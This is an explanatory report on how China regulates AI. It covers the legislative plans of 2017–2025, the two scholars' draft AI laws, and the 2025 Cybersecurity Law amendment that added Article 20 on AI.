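# China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law amendment and the debate over a dedicated AI law

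## How an AI law got onto China's legislative agenda, 2017–2024

China has no single national law on artificial intelligence (AI). It regulates AI through ministry rules for particular uses and through general laws on data, personal information and network security. One of those general laws is the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017. On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the permanent body of China's legislature, amended it and added Article 20, the law's first article on AI. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026.

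The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law then became evidence in the debate over a dedicated AI law. It could be a stopgap until an AI law was ready, a foundation for one, or a substitute for it. Which reading is most plausible depends largely on how close China had been to passing an AI law, and judging that requires knowing how China ranks its legislation and how it announces what it intends to pass.

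### The ranks of Chinese legislation

China's constitution ranks above all other legislation. Laws, which the National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee pass, rank second; China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* puts their number at a little over 200. The State Council's administrative regulations rank third, followed by the departmental rules of ministries and regulators. A lower text may not conflict with a higher one. The NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets this order. It also divides lawmaking power among state bodies and sets their procedures, as the website NPC Observer explained in *NPC 2023* (2023).

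A legal text's rank limits what it can do. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry may not reduce people's rights or add to their duties without a basis in a law or a State Council act. Every departmental rule on AI therefore needs such a basis, and regulators have used the Cybersecurity Law as one. Only a law can define a crime or change the basic rules of civil law.

The power to create penalties follows the same order. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, only a law can create a penalty that restricts personal liberty, while State Council regulations can create the other kinds. Where no law or State Council regulation exists, a ministry can create only warnings, public criticism and fines up to a ceiling that the State Council sets.

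By late 2023, three sets of departmental rules governed AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued all of them jointly with other agencies. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, those on synthetic media such as deepfakes on 10 January 2023, and the interim measures on generative AI services on 15 August 2023. Observers outside mainland China sometimes call such rules laws. For example, a research note by the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2025) named the European Union and mainland China as the only major economies with dedicated laws on AI applications, which is true of mainland China only if departmental rules count as laws.

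### How legislative plans work

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish an annual legislative plan. The State Council's plan lists the bills its ministries are drafting for the legislature, along with its own regulations. The Standing Committee's plan lists the bills it expects to review, whoever drafts them. Each Standing Committee also adopts a plan for its whole five-year term, and the Communist Party's central leadership must approve it.

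NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020) distinguishes the five-year plan's three categories by how ready their projects are: the Standing Committee should "in principle" complete Category I projects within its term, Category II projects need more work, and Category III holds unnumbered topics whose feasibility is still in doubt. The Standing Committee's annual plan has its own lower tier of preparatory items, which the responsible bodies are to research and draft. The Committee reviews these items only if they are ready.

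When a bill starts in the State Council, China's cabinet, a ministry drafts it, the Ministry of Justice reviews it, and the State Council approves it and submits it to the Standing Committee. The Committee normally reviews a new law three times before voting, and it can add further reviews if serious issues remain.

The timetable in these plans is not binding. Zhao Leji, the chairman of the Standing Committee, called the current five-year plan "aspirational and guiding in nature", in NPC Observer's (2023) translation. According to the same analysis, the previous two legislatures reviewed about 75% of their Category I projects and about 25% of those in Category II, and a review did not always end in a vote.

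Projects in the lower tiers can move quickly or hardly at all. A revision of the Counterespionage Law started in the lower tier and was adopted in April 2023. The Telecommunications Law, by contrast, was a Category II project in 2018, according to USITO's *NPC Releases Five-Year Legislation Plan*, and was still a preparatory item in 2024.

### From the 2017 plan to the listing of June 2023

The call for AI legislation goes back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the State Council's July 2017 strategy for AI up to 2030. Under the plan, China was to have initial norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" by 2020, the "initial establishment of AI laws and regulations" by 2025, and a more comprehensive body of them by 2030 (translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*).

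The State Council also called for study of civil and criminal responsibility, privacy and property, the use of information, and a system for tracing who is accountable when AI is involved. It wanted faster work on safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. None of this required a single statute, because separate laws and rules for each field would have met the 2025 goal just as well.

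Under the same document, the laws were to ensure the "healthy development of AI". Xi Jinping also used that phrase at a Politburo study session that DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) covers, and in 2025 it replaced "AI law" in the State Council's plan.

The legislature included AI legislation in its five-year plan of September 2018, but placed it in Category III, as a research project to be reviewed once mature. In March 2019 the NPC spokesman Zhang Yesui announced work on a number of laws relevant to AI. CGTN's *China to legislate on personal information protection, AI* listed as examples a data security law, a personal information protection law and a revision of the law on scientific and technological progress. The Standing Committee passed all three in 2021. At that stage, the legislature was addressing AI through related laws, while the separate AI project remained a research topic.

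On 6 June 2023, the State Council published its legislative plan for the year. An annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists the projects and the bodies responsible for drafting them. It has two groups of bills. The first contains 17 bills that the Council planned to submit (拟提请) to the Standing Committee, each with a named drafting body. The "draft artificial intelligence law" (人工智能法草案) is in the second group, which the Council would "prepare to submit to the NPC Standing Committee for review" (预备提请全国人大常委会审议). The annex lists the 34 bills in this group in a single unnumbered sentence, with no drafting body named for any of them.

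Much of the press missed the difference. The *South China Morning Post*'s *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (Feng, 2023) reported that China expected to have a draft ready for lawmakers within the year, among "more than 50 measures" up for review, a figure that fits the two groups of 17 and 34 added together. The party-run Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said more firmly that the draft would go to the Standing Committee in 2023. Other reports were more careful. Caixin Global's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) described the timeline as unclear, and TechNode (2023) noted that the State Council had set none. The State Council's own English summary (2023) counted only the 17 bills and did not mention AI.

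Chinese experts who spoke to the *Global Times* treated an AI law as overdue and urgent. Li Zonghui, vice president of an institute for cyber and AI law in Nanjing, traced it to the "top-level design" of 2017 and argued that the spread of AI in medicine, finance and transport was already infringing on individual rights. Zhu Tingshao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned of fabricated information and of criminals using AI as an "accelerator". Neither offered evidence that a bill was close.

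Bills on the State Council's preparatory list could still reach the legislature in under a year, though the AI law did not. Seven of the list's 34 bills, including amendments to the Accounting Law and the Statistics Law, made the NPC Standing Committee's list of first reviews for 2024, and the Committee reviewed those two in April of that year.

### What the legislature's own plans contained

The NPC Standing Committee released its 2023 plan on 29 May, eight days before the State Council released its own. NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) lists ten new laws in the lower tier, from a Pharmacists Law to a Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, but no AI law. The Standing Committee had settled its plan in April, which may have been too early to reflect the State Council's entry for an AI law.

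The five-year plan of September 2023 lists 130 numbered projects, none of them an AI law, according to the bilingual text from NPC Observer (2023). Timing cannot explain the omission. The plan mentions AI in an open clause at the end of Category I, which allows the Standing Committee to schedule unlisted bills where the Party's priorities require them, including bills to "推进科技创新和人工智能健康发展" ("advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence").

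This was a promotion from Category III. The previous plan had a similar clause, which the legislature used to pass a fair number of bills on defence and national security. Even so, NPC Observer read the clause as giving an AI bill the same priority as other Category I projects, without guaranteeing that the legislature would consider one. The last numbered project in that category, number 79, was a revision of the Cybersecurity Law.

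Months after the headlines about a draft within the year, the agencies responsible for an AI law were still at the research stage. In 2023 the NPC delegate Fang Lan and others had submitted a bill calling for an AI law to protect human rights, regulate ethics, set up a regulatory framework and further international cooperation. Such bills almost never become law directly; a committee of the NPC consults the agencies concerned and reports back. According to *January 2024*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Changhao, 2024), the committee replied that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and liability for harm. The committee said it would urge them to speed up drafting so that an AI law could enter the Standing Committee's annual plan "when the conditions are ripe".

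In May 2024 the two bodies published their plans a day apart. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024), its work plan for the year, came out on 8 May and scheduled 39 bills for review. The revision of the Cybersecurity Law was one of the 23 due for a first reading. The plan listed "人工智能健康发展" ("the healthy development of artificial intelligence") among several research subjects at the end of the preparatory items, after all the titled bills. The relevant bodies were to press on with research and drafting, and the Committee would "视情安排审议" ("arrange review depending on circumstances"). The untitled AI entry was a weaker commitment than the titled bills in this tier, which NPC Observer (2024) describes as likely to pass eventually but unlikely to come up that year.

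On 9 May the State Council issued its own plan, with 21 bills for submission. The draft AI law's status had not changed from the year before. It was not among the 21, and *China’s State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (Wininger, 2024) reported it separately as a bill that the Council was preparing to submit.

The State Council and the legislature did differ, but less than a comparison of titles suggests. The State Council named a bill in a public plan, while the NPC Standing Committee named a subject and kept that wording after the State Council's plan appeared. Neither had scheduled an AI law for review, however, and the NPC committee that answered the delegates wanted the drafting to go faster. The most likely explanation is that the legislature had no draft to schedule. It gave changes to the Cybersecurity Law a firmer place than an AI law in both its five-year plan and its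 2024 plan.

At an internet law conference in Beijing on 11 July 2024, Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave reasons for going slowly on legislation. According to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Wang argued that too much concern for safety could make China lose its competitive position, and that "not developing" was itself the greatest insecurity.

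Wang then set out an order of preference. Lawmakers should first extend existing law through legislative or judicial interpretation, for example on the use of copyrighted works to train models. For particular applications, such as connected vehicles, local governments or the State Council could make rules under authorisation. Where industry urgently needed legal rules, lawmakers should pass "small, fast, and nimble" legislation or amend existing laws. A general AI law would cover only basic questions common to the whole field and would have to fit with the Cybersecurity Law and the laws on data and personal information.

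Geopolitechs took the speech as the legislature's fullest account so far of its thinking on an AI law, and concluded that none would pass for at least two to three years. The forecast rested on one speech, but the plans also support it. While the AI law was still in the State Council's plan, Wang recommended several methods that included amending an existing law. The Standing Committee took that step in October 2025.

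The government published no draft during these two years. In *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the law firm Akin expected the State Council to submit one during 2024 but noted that the text was not public. People had to rely on legal scholars for an idea of what a Chinese AI law might contain. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) notes that two groups of scholars responded to the June 2023 listing with competing drafts.

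## The draft AI laws written by scholars, 2023–2024

Two groups of scholars wrote complete drafts of an AI law. A team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, published the Model Artificial Intelligence Law on 15 August 2023 and version 2.0 on 16 April 2024. Seven other experts published the Artificial Intelligence Law (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars), or Scholars' Draft, on 16 March 2024. Neither draft was a government bill, and in 2026 Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* still found no official draft.

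### Who wrote the drafts, and how much weight they carry

The Model Law came out of a CASS research project on AI ethics and regulation chaired by Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's office for cyber and information law. Webster and Zhou write in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum of several analysts' comments on the text, that the team offered version 1.0 as a reference for legislative work and planned from the start to revise it. Version 2.0 was drafted by a broader group from 20 academies and universities and one company, some of whom advised the government on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

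Seven people wrote the Scholars' Draft. Six taught at universities, among them Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law. The seventh, Cheng Ying, worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The English edition, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), opens with a translator's note that calls it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". That overstates its status, since the draft was a suggestion to lawmakers.

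Such suggestions sometimes influence Chinese legislation. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 as a case in which experts substantially shaped the process. But that process was slow. A government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on the subject in the early 2000s, well over a decade before the law was passed. Zhou recalled in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* that China had started "very early".

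The team finished a draft in 2005, but the project then stalled for years. According to Webster and Zhou, technology and law had changed so much by the time lawmakers returned to it in the late 2010s that little of the 2005 text is visible in the final law. Li and Chen's *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) describes the 2021 law as inspired by the European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation.

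Lawmakers also did not adopt Zhou Hanhua's proposal for a new personal data agency, one of the scholars' main institutional ideas. The law instead gave the Cyberspace Administration of China a coordinating role and left supervision divided among several ministries, as Mingli Shi pointed out in the DigiChina forum. The Model Law proposed a similar agency for AI.

### The Model Law: permits for a negative list

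*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (DigiChina, 2023) would create a National AI Office as the main regulator (Article 12). The office would draw up a "negative list" of AI products and services, based on their importance to the economy and society and the harm they could do if attacked or misused (Article 23). Products and services on the list would need a permit, and all others would need only registration ("filing").

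A company must obtain a permit before it develops or offers a listed product (Article 24). The applicant must be a legal entity established in mainland China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and it needs specialist staff, ethics and quality controls, and an emergency plan (Article 25). The office has 10 working days for a first check and 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of 10 days (Article 27). The company has to apply again if a technical improvement or a new group of users changes the risks (Article 29), so a developer that updates its models every few months could have to reapply often.

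For products off the list, the provider files basic information and a safety self-assessment within 10 working days of launch (Article 44).

Version 1.0 also sets duties that do not depend on the list. Developers and providers must test their systems before release (Article 33) and work to prevent harmful bias (Article 37). If the user asks, providers must explain decisions that greatly affect a person (Article 36). They must also audit their systems at least every two years (Article 46). Developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, must set up an oversight body made up mostly of outsiders and publish a social responsibility report every year (Article 43). Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, considered this division of duties between developers and providers a major advance on the 2023 measures on generative AI, which treat both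 as service providers.

The text does not specify what the negative list would contain. Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI and Mingli Shi saw this as the main uncertainty. A long or vague list could hold back the industry, while a short one might miss serious risks. Chen objected separately that the draft gave no special treatment to open-source models, whose developers often lack the resources for continuous compliance work.

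Version 2.0 kept the negative list and the single regulator but reduced the filing requirements. Services off the list would have to file only once they reached a certain number of users, and companies that only developed AI without offering it would not have to file. Zhou Hui explained this version in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a written symposium that Beihang University's journal published in May 2024 (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

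The new version also reduced liability for those who provide open-source AI free of charge, which partly met Chen's objection. It called for copyright rules that would let developers use protected works for training, whereas Version 1.0 had provided only for exploring suitable intellectual property systems (Article 10). Zhou Hui and Wang and colleagues list other additions, including an expert committee on AI ethics, duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax credits for spending on safety. Version 2.0 also proposed special AI zones, whose host cities would have more freedom to set their own rules.

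The team's version 3.0, from June 2025, added a safe harbour from liability for generative AI and protection for whistleblowers, according to Zhou, Cao and colleagues in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. A group at Zhejiang University produced another draft in 2026.

### The Scholars' Draft: extra duties for critical AI

The Scholars' Draft has no negative list. A company needs a licence only where some other law or State Council regulation requires one (Article 49). The draft concentrates instead on "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as:

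- AI in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use;
- other cases that laws or State Council regulations add.

Regulators decide which systems count as critical AI and announce the results (Article 62). Providers must register within seven working days of the notice (Article 53). Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a safety unit and name a responsible person (Article 52), assess the risks at least once a year (Article 54), disclose them to users (Article 55) and prepare an emergency plan (Article 56). All other developers and providers must assess the risks before launch and keep the record for three years (Article 42).

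Under the draft, existing State Council departments would each supervise AI in their own field (Article 59), with a national coordination mechanism (Article 58) but no new agency. This would be easier to set up than the Model Law's National AI Office, which, as Shi observed, could work only if other agencies gave up some of their authority. But several regulators would still claim the same subject, an overlap that Chinese lawyers call "nine dragons governing the water".

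The Scholars' Draft devotes 18 of its 96 articles to support for industry (Articles 14–31), compared with 8 of 73 in Model Law 1.0 (Articles 15–22). Both texts provide for public computing power, shared data and training for specialists. The Scholars' Draft adds insurance for AI products (Article 26) and tax credits (Article 29).

It also exempts scientific research, personal and family use, and free open-source AI from the whole law, and leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission (Article 95). Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, defended these exemptions in the Beihang symposium, arguing that university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out the law's risk assessments and that people who release open-source models have little control over what others do with them. The open-source exemption covers free models of any size, even those large enough to count as critical AI.

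### Liability, training data and fines

On liability, copyright and large fines, the drafts go further than departmental rules can.

Under Article 66 of Model Law 1.0, a developer or provider that has neglected its duties must compensate people whose personal rights its AI has harmed, unless it proves that it was not at fault. The Scholars' Draft shifts the burden of proof this way only for critical AI. For ordinary AI, the provider is liable if it failed to meet its obligations under the law (Article 85).

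The Scholars' Draft holds a company liable if it builds a product on someone else's foundation model and breaks the law with it. The model's provider shares the liability only if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and did nothing, and providers of open-source models do not share it (Article 90). When a user infringes someone's rights with an AI service, the victim can notify the provider, which is liable for the additional damage if it does not act promptly (Article 87).

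Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment, provided the use differs from the material's original purpose and does not interfere with its normal use or unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would also have to identify their sources prominently. In the symposium, Cheng Ying gave the practical reason for such a rule, saying that most Chinese models trained on foreign open-source datasets, partly because copyright kept developers from using good Chinese collections such as the academic database CNKI.

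The two drafts set similar penalties. For serious violations, Model Law 1.0 sets a maximum of 50 million yuan (about $7 million in 2024) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61). The Scholars' Draft is more permissive about bringing products to market but sets a slightly higher maximum penalty, at 50 million yuan or 5% (Article 82).

### One chatbot under both drafts

Suppose that a Chinese company trains its own large model and wants to offer the public a general-purpose chatbot.

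Under Model Law 2.0, the company would first check the negative list. If the regulator had listed large general models, the company would need a permit before starting development. If not, it could train and launch the chatbot without approval, and would file with the regulator only when it had enough users. In either case, it would have to meet the general duties on fairness, explanation, ethics review and security. Zhou Hui said in the symposium that these duties last for the system's whole life cycle.

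Under the Scholars' Draft, the company could start development without a permit but would have to assess the risks before launch. It would also have to tell users about the chatbot's main functions and limits (Article 33), prevent illegal content (Article 47) and build hidden identifiers into the output, with visible ones where the public might be misled (Article 48). The chatbot would probably count as general-purpose AI because it has broad abilities that apply in many fields. The company would then have to use "value alignment" and other technical means to make it safe, and report regular safety assessments to the regulator (Article 77).

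If the model later passed the thresholds for critical AI, the company would receive a notice and have seven working days to register. The annual assessments and other extra duties would then apply. In a lawsuit over harm from the chatbot, the company would now have to prove that it was not at fault.

The company could not work out its position from either text, because the drafters left regulators to set the contents of the negative list, the user threshold and the size of a critical model. A small chatbot off the negative list might need less paperwork under Model Law 2.0 than under the Scholars' Draft, while a large one on the list would face a much higher barrier. The Cyberspace Administration already required many providers to register their algorithms before launch, and its lists held 2,579 entries by August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. The Scholars' Draft would leave existing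 registration duties in force (Article 53).

### The dispute over whether to legislate

The Beihang symposium's editors wrote that the drafts had helped make support for AI legislation the mainstream academic view, although the aims, structure and rules of such legislation were still in dispute. Seven of the eight contributors had worked on one of the two drafts. The symposium is therefore better evidence of how supporters of an AI law disagreed than of whether China needed one.

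Zhou Hui argued that the existing rules ranked too low in the legal hierarchy, which limited what they could cover and how regulators could act. Cheng Ying reported that companies could not tell how the assessment of large models related to the ethics review, and that the two partly overlapped. A statute could establish a single system or add another layer. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer who commented on the Model Law in the DigiChina forum, expected its filings and assessments to overlap with those under data protection law. Neither Model Law 1.0 nor the Scholars' Draft repeals any existing rule, so Dorwart's concern applies to both.

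The argument about liability is stronger. Cheng wrote that existing rules put most of the responsibility on the company that offers a service, even when it has little control over the underlying model. Dividing responsibility among that company, the model's developer and the user would require legislation, though amending an existing law could be enough.

Zhang Linghan argued that an AI law would help China gain the larger part it needed in global rule-making. Countries were competing in legal "soft power" as well as technology, Zhang said, and the European Union had just passed its AI Act. But China was already gaining influence without an AI law. Wang and colleagues note that in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity, with the support of more than 140 countries.

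The symposium's contributors disagreed most about how much a single law could settle. Zheng Zhifeng, who also co-wrote the Scholars' Draft, warned against expecting one statute to solve every problem. Even the Civil Code, which rests on a much older body of law, leaves many questions open, and scholars had not yet agreed on the basic categories of AI law. Zheng expected a text "coarse rather than fine" (宜粗不宜细), with separate laws to follow on data and on uses such as self-driving cars. Cheng also preferred broad principles, and wanted lighter duties for small companies because identical rules would favour large ones.

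Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang were more confident that lawmakers could now build a unified system. They argued that the risks had become stable and easier to classify, even as more powerful models such as OpenAI's video generator Sora appeared. They offered no data for this, and ChatGPT was only eighteen months old when they wrote.

Outside the symposium, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications found the goals of China's AI legislation unclear and its regulatory methods rigid. In *人工智能立法:欧盟经验与中国路径* (Xu and Zhang, 2024), or "AI legislation: EU experience and China's path", they warned that treating too many issues as security matters would hurt innovation. They still proposed a law, with general provisions for all AI and specific provisions for particular uses.

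Wang and colleagues made the clearest academic case against an early unified law. They recommended nearly the same steps as Wang Hongyu of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, while work on a comprehensive statute continued gradually. Their article cites a news report from the day of Wang Hongyu's speech. The five authors did not oppose an AI law as such, since all five names appear among the creators of Model Law 3.0. In May 2026, Yao Xu of Fudan University was still arguing for "moving fast in small steps" in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*.

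Both sides used the slogan that "not developing" is the greatest insecurity. Zhang Linghan quoted it in the symposium, from a newspaper report on Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business leaders, as a reason to pass a law that promoted the industry. Two months later, Wang Hongyu used it as a reason to go slowly.

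## 2025: the AI law leaves the plan and an AI article enters the Cybersecurity Law

In May 2025 the State Council left the draft AI law out of its legislative plan, after keeping it on the preparatory list for two years. It issued the plan in *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), a notice dated 4 May. The annex lists 16 bills for submission to the NPC Standing Committee and another 25 that the Council was preparing to submit. Neither group includes an AI bill. The main text has one short sentence on AI, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture: "推进人工智能健康发展立法工作" ("advance legislative work for the healthy development of artificial intelligence").

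### From a named bill to a subject

The new sentence names no bill or drafting body. It could cover one statute, several, or changes to existing laws. The practical loss was small, because the 2023 and 2024 entries had no drafting body either. But other preparatory bills stayed in the plan, including the long-delayed Telecommunications Law. The Party's central leadership had approved the plan, so the omission was probably deliberate. The State Council gave no reason for the omission in the plan, and *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025), an English summary from the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention AI.

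Work on an AI law could still continue. Under the plan, departments were to keep studying projects it did not list and to quickly finish any bills that the Party leadership or the State Council assigned them.

The legislature's position hardly changed. The NPC Standing Committee settled its own 2025 plan on 18 April and listed the Cybersecurity Law revision as number 22 of 23 bills for first review. "Healthy development of artificial intelligence" came at the end of the preparatory items, as in 2024. Changhao (2025) noted in *March 2025* that the Committee's March work report had likewise scheduled the Cybersecurity Law revision but promised only to intensify research on AI, along with autonomous driving, aerospace and other emerging sectors.

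By May, then, the State Council had moved to the legislature's wording.

An NPC committee reported at the end of 2024 that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading work on an AI law and had a "framework draft", according to Changhao (2025), in *February 2025*. A year earlier, the agencies had told the same committee only of preliminary research. The proposed law left the plan a few months after the government had its first known draft. This timing suggests that officials had not given up on the law, although a framework draft may be little more than an outline.

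### Where "healthy development" came from

The new wording followed a speech by Xi Jinping on 25 April 2025, nine days before the date on the State Council's plan. Speaking at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018, Xi called for the "healthy and orderly development" of AI and told officials to speed up work on "the relevant laws and regulations". The quotations come from *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of Xinhua's report published by the Georgetown research centre CSET. The report does not mention a dedicated AI law.

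The phrase was already in the State Council's 2017 AI strategy and the legislature's more recent plans, so it did not originate with Xi's speech. It is also common in Chinese law outside AI. For example, Article 1 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, promotes the "healthy development" of the use of information technology in the economy and society. At most, the speech gave a familiar phrase new authority while the State Council was finishing its plan.

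In comments collected by Webster and Loke in *Forum*, specialists disagreed about what the call for laws meant. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expected "imminent regulatory action". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought the speech might be a push for faster safety rules, but doubted it would make much difference because the standard-setting agencies already had detailed work plans. Neither comment predicted an AI law.

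### The delegates' proposal of June 2025

Some NPC delegates still wanted a dedicated AI law. On 17 June 2025 the *Legal Daily* ran a front-page report on several who had proposed a comprehensive one, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law*. *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025), an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database, described the proposal as a motion that the Standing Committee had announced. That wording makes a suggestion from individual delegates sound like a decision of the legislature.

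*China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* (Werner, 2025) lists five areas covered by the proposal: support for industry, risk classification, ethics, international competition and cooperation, and legal responsibility. The delegates wanted four classes of AI, much like those in the European Union's AI Act: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks, and low-risk systems. They also wanted the law to define illegal acts and set rules for liability and compensation.

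The AI law made no public progress in 2025. NPC committees report on delegates' bills each December, and *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2026) found no meaningful news of the law in that year's reports.

### How AI entered the amendment

The revision of the Cybersecurity Law began before an AI law was on any annual plan. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the dates. The Party's cyberspace office, which shares its staff and leadership with the Cyberspace Administration, consulted the public on a first draft from 12 to 29 September 2022, nine months before the State Council first listed an AI law. A second consultation ran from 28 March to 27 April 2025. The Standing Committee then reviewed a bill at its sessions of 8 to 12 September and 24 to 28 October.

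Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) notes that the bill submitted for first review contained nothing on AI. Its purpose was to update the law's penalties. After that review, the legislature sought views from provinces, central departments, research institutions and some NPC delegates. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reports that the public also submitted 162 comments.

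The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which revises bills between reviews, met on 28 September and 15 October. In its report of 24 October, the committee recommended a new provision on AI. Some members of the Standing Committee, local authorities and members of the public had suggested that the law respond to the rapid development of AI by supporting innovation, building infrastructure and preventing risks, and the committee agreed. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) translates the report in full.

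Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, announced on 23 October that lawmakers would add a single article on AI to the law. CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025) reports that he described the revision as a "small incision" (小切口) into the law's system of liability and the new article as a "provision of principle" (原则性规定). Xinhua's account of the same NPC Standing Committee press conference calls the article a "framework provision" (框架性规定). The first term suggests a general statement, while the second suggests that details would follow.

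Wang closely followed Xi's April speech in arguing that AI was a strategic technology driving a new scientific and industrial revolution but also brought unprecedented risks. According to a summary by the consultancy China Policy, Wang said the article would carry out Xi's directives to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025) adds that Wang wanted to address the challenges AI posed for the online environment. Neither the committee's report nor these accounts of Wang's remarks mention a dedicated AI law.

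The Standing Committee passed the amendment on 28 October, less than seven weeks after the session that first reviewed it. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) featured AI in its headline, although the AI article was only one of the amendment's 14 items. Ten of the others dealt with penalties and other legal liability.

### What Article 20 requires

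Article 20 has two paragraphs, and the subject of both is "the state". In Geopolitechs' translation, the state shall:

- "support" basic research in AI and the development of key technologies such as algorithms;
- "promote" the construction of infrastructure such as training data resources and computing power;
- "improve" ethical norms for AI;
- "strengthen" risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision;
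- "promote" the sound development and application of AI;
- "support" new methods of cybersecurity management and use technologies such as AI to improve protection.

The first five points form the first paragraph. Nearly all of their content was in Xi's April speech, which called for basic research, computing power, data resources, ethical criteria and systems for monitoring risks. "Sound development" translates 健康发展, which usually appears in English as "healthy development".

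The last point, which forms the second paragraph of Article 20, is adapted from the 2016 law. The second paragraph of that law's Article 18 had a sentence on improving cybersecurity with "new network technologies". The amendment deleted that paragraph and put an updated version, with AI as its example, into Article 20.

Lawmakers changed the text during the October session. The version for the second review called on the state to "innovate and enhance" AI safety supervision. The final version calls for strengthening supervision but not innovating in it, and it promotes the application of AI as well as its development. Geopolitechs' introduction still quotes the earlier version, which can confuse readers who compare translations.

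Article 20 places no duty on anyone who develops, sells or uses AI. It does not require companies to assess a model, register it or label its output. It also does not specify which agency should supervise AI, by when, or with what powers. The rest of the amendment is different. The new paragraph in Article 42, for example, requires "network operators" that handle personal information to comply with the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law.

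Article 20 carries no penalty either. Each penalty provision in the amendment lists the articles it enforces, and none lists Article 20. The unchanged penalty provisions date from 2016, before the law had an article on AI.

The higher fines can still affect AI companies, because most of them run online services and so count as network operators. Article 20 would require nothing of the company that offers the public a chatbot, but if poor security led to a large leak of users' data, Article 61 would now allow a fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan. The old maximum for an ordinary network operator was 100,000 yuan, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). If the company failed to remove prohibited content and the consequences were particularly severe, Article 69 would allow a fine of up to 10 million yuan. The same fines would apply if the company's service used no AI.

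Some commentary credited the amendment with much more than it contains. In a November 2025 update, Werner described four measures that are not in it: new systems for classifying AI risks, labelling rules for AI-generated media, penalties for deepfakes and stronger bans on social scoring.

### What a dedicated AI law would add

Article 20 covers much less than the scholars' drafts. The Global Times listed the main subjects of the 2024 Scholars' Draft as development and promotion, rights protection, security obligations, supervision, special uses, international cooperation and legal responsibility. Article 20 covers development and promotion in outline, mentions supervision briefly and omits the other five.

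It also has no definition of AI, so it cannot settle which systems a later rule may cover. It does not sort AI by risk, as both the delegates' proposal and the Scholars' Draft did. It gives people harmed by AI systems no new legal claim. It has no rules on whether training AI on copyrighted books is legal or whether users can own pictures they make with AI. The draft by Zhang and colleagues covers both.

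Departmental rules could not fill the gap on civil liability, so it would remain until the legislature acted.

### Substitute, foundation or stopgap

Commentators in late 2025 agreed that Article 20 was general, and disagreed about what it meant for an AI law.

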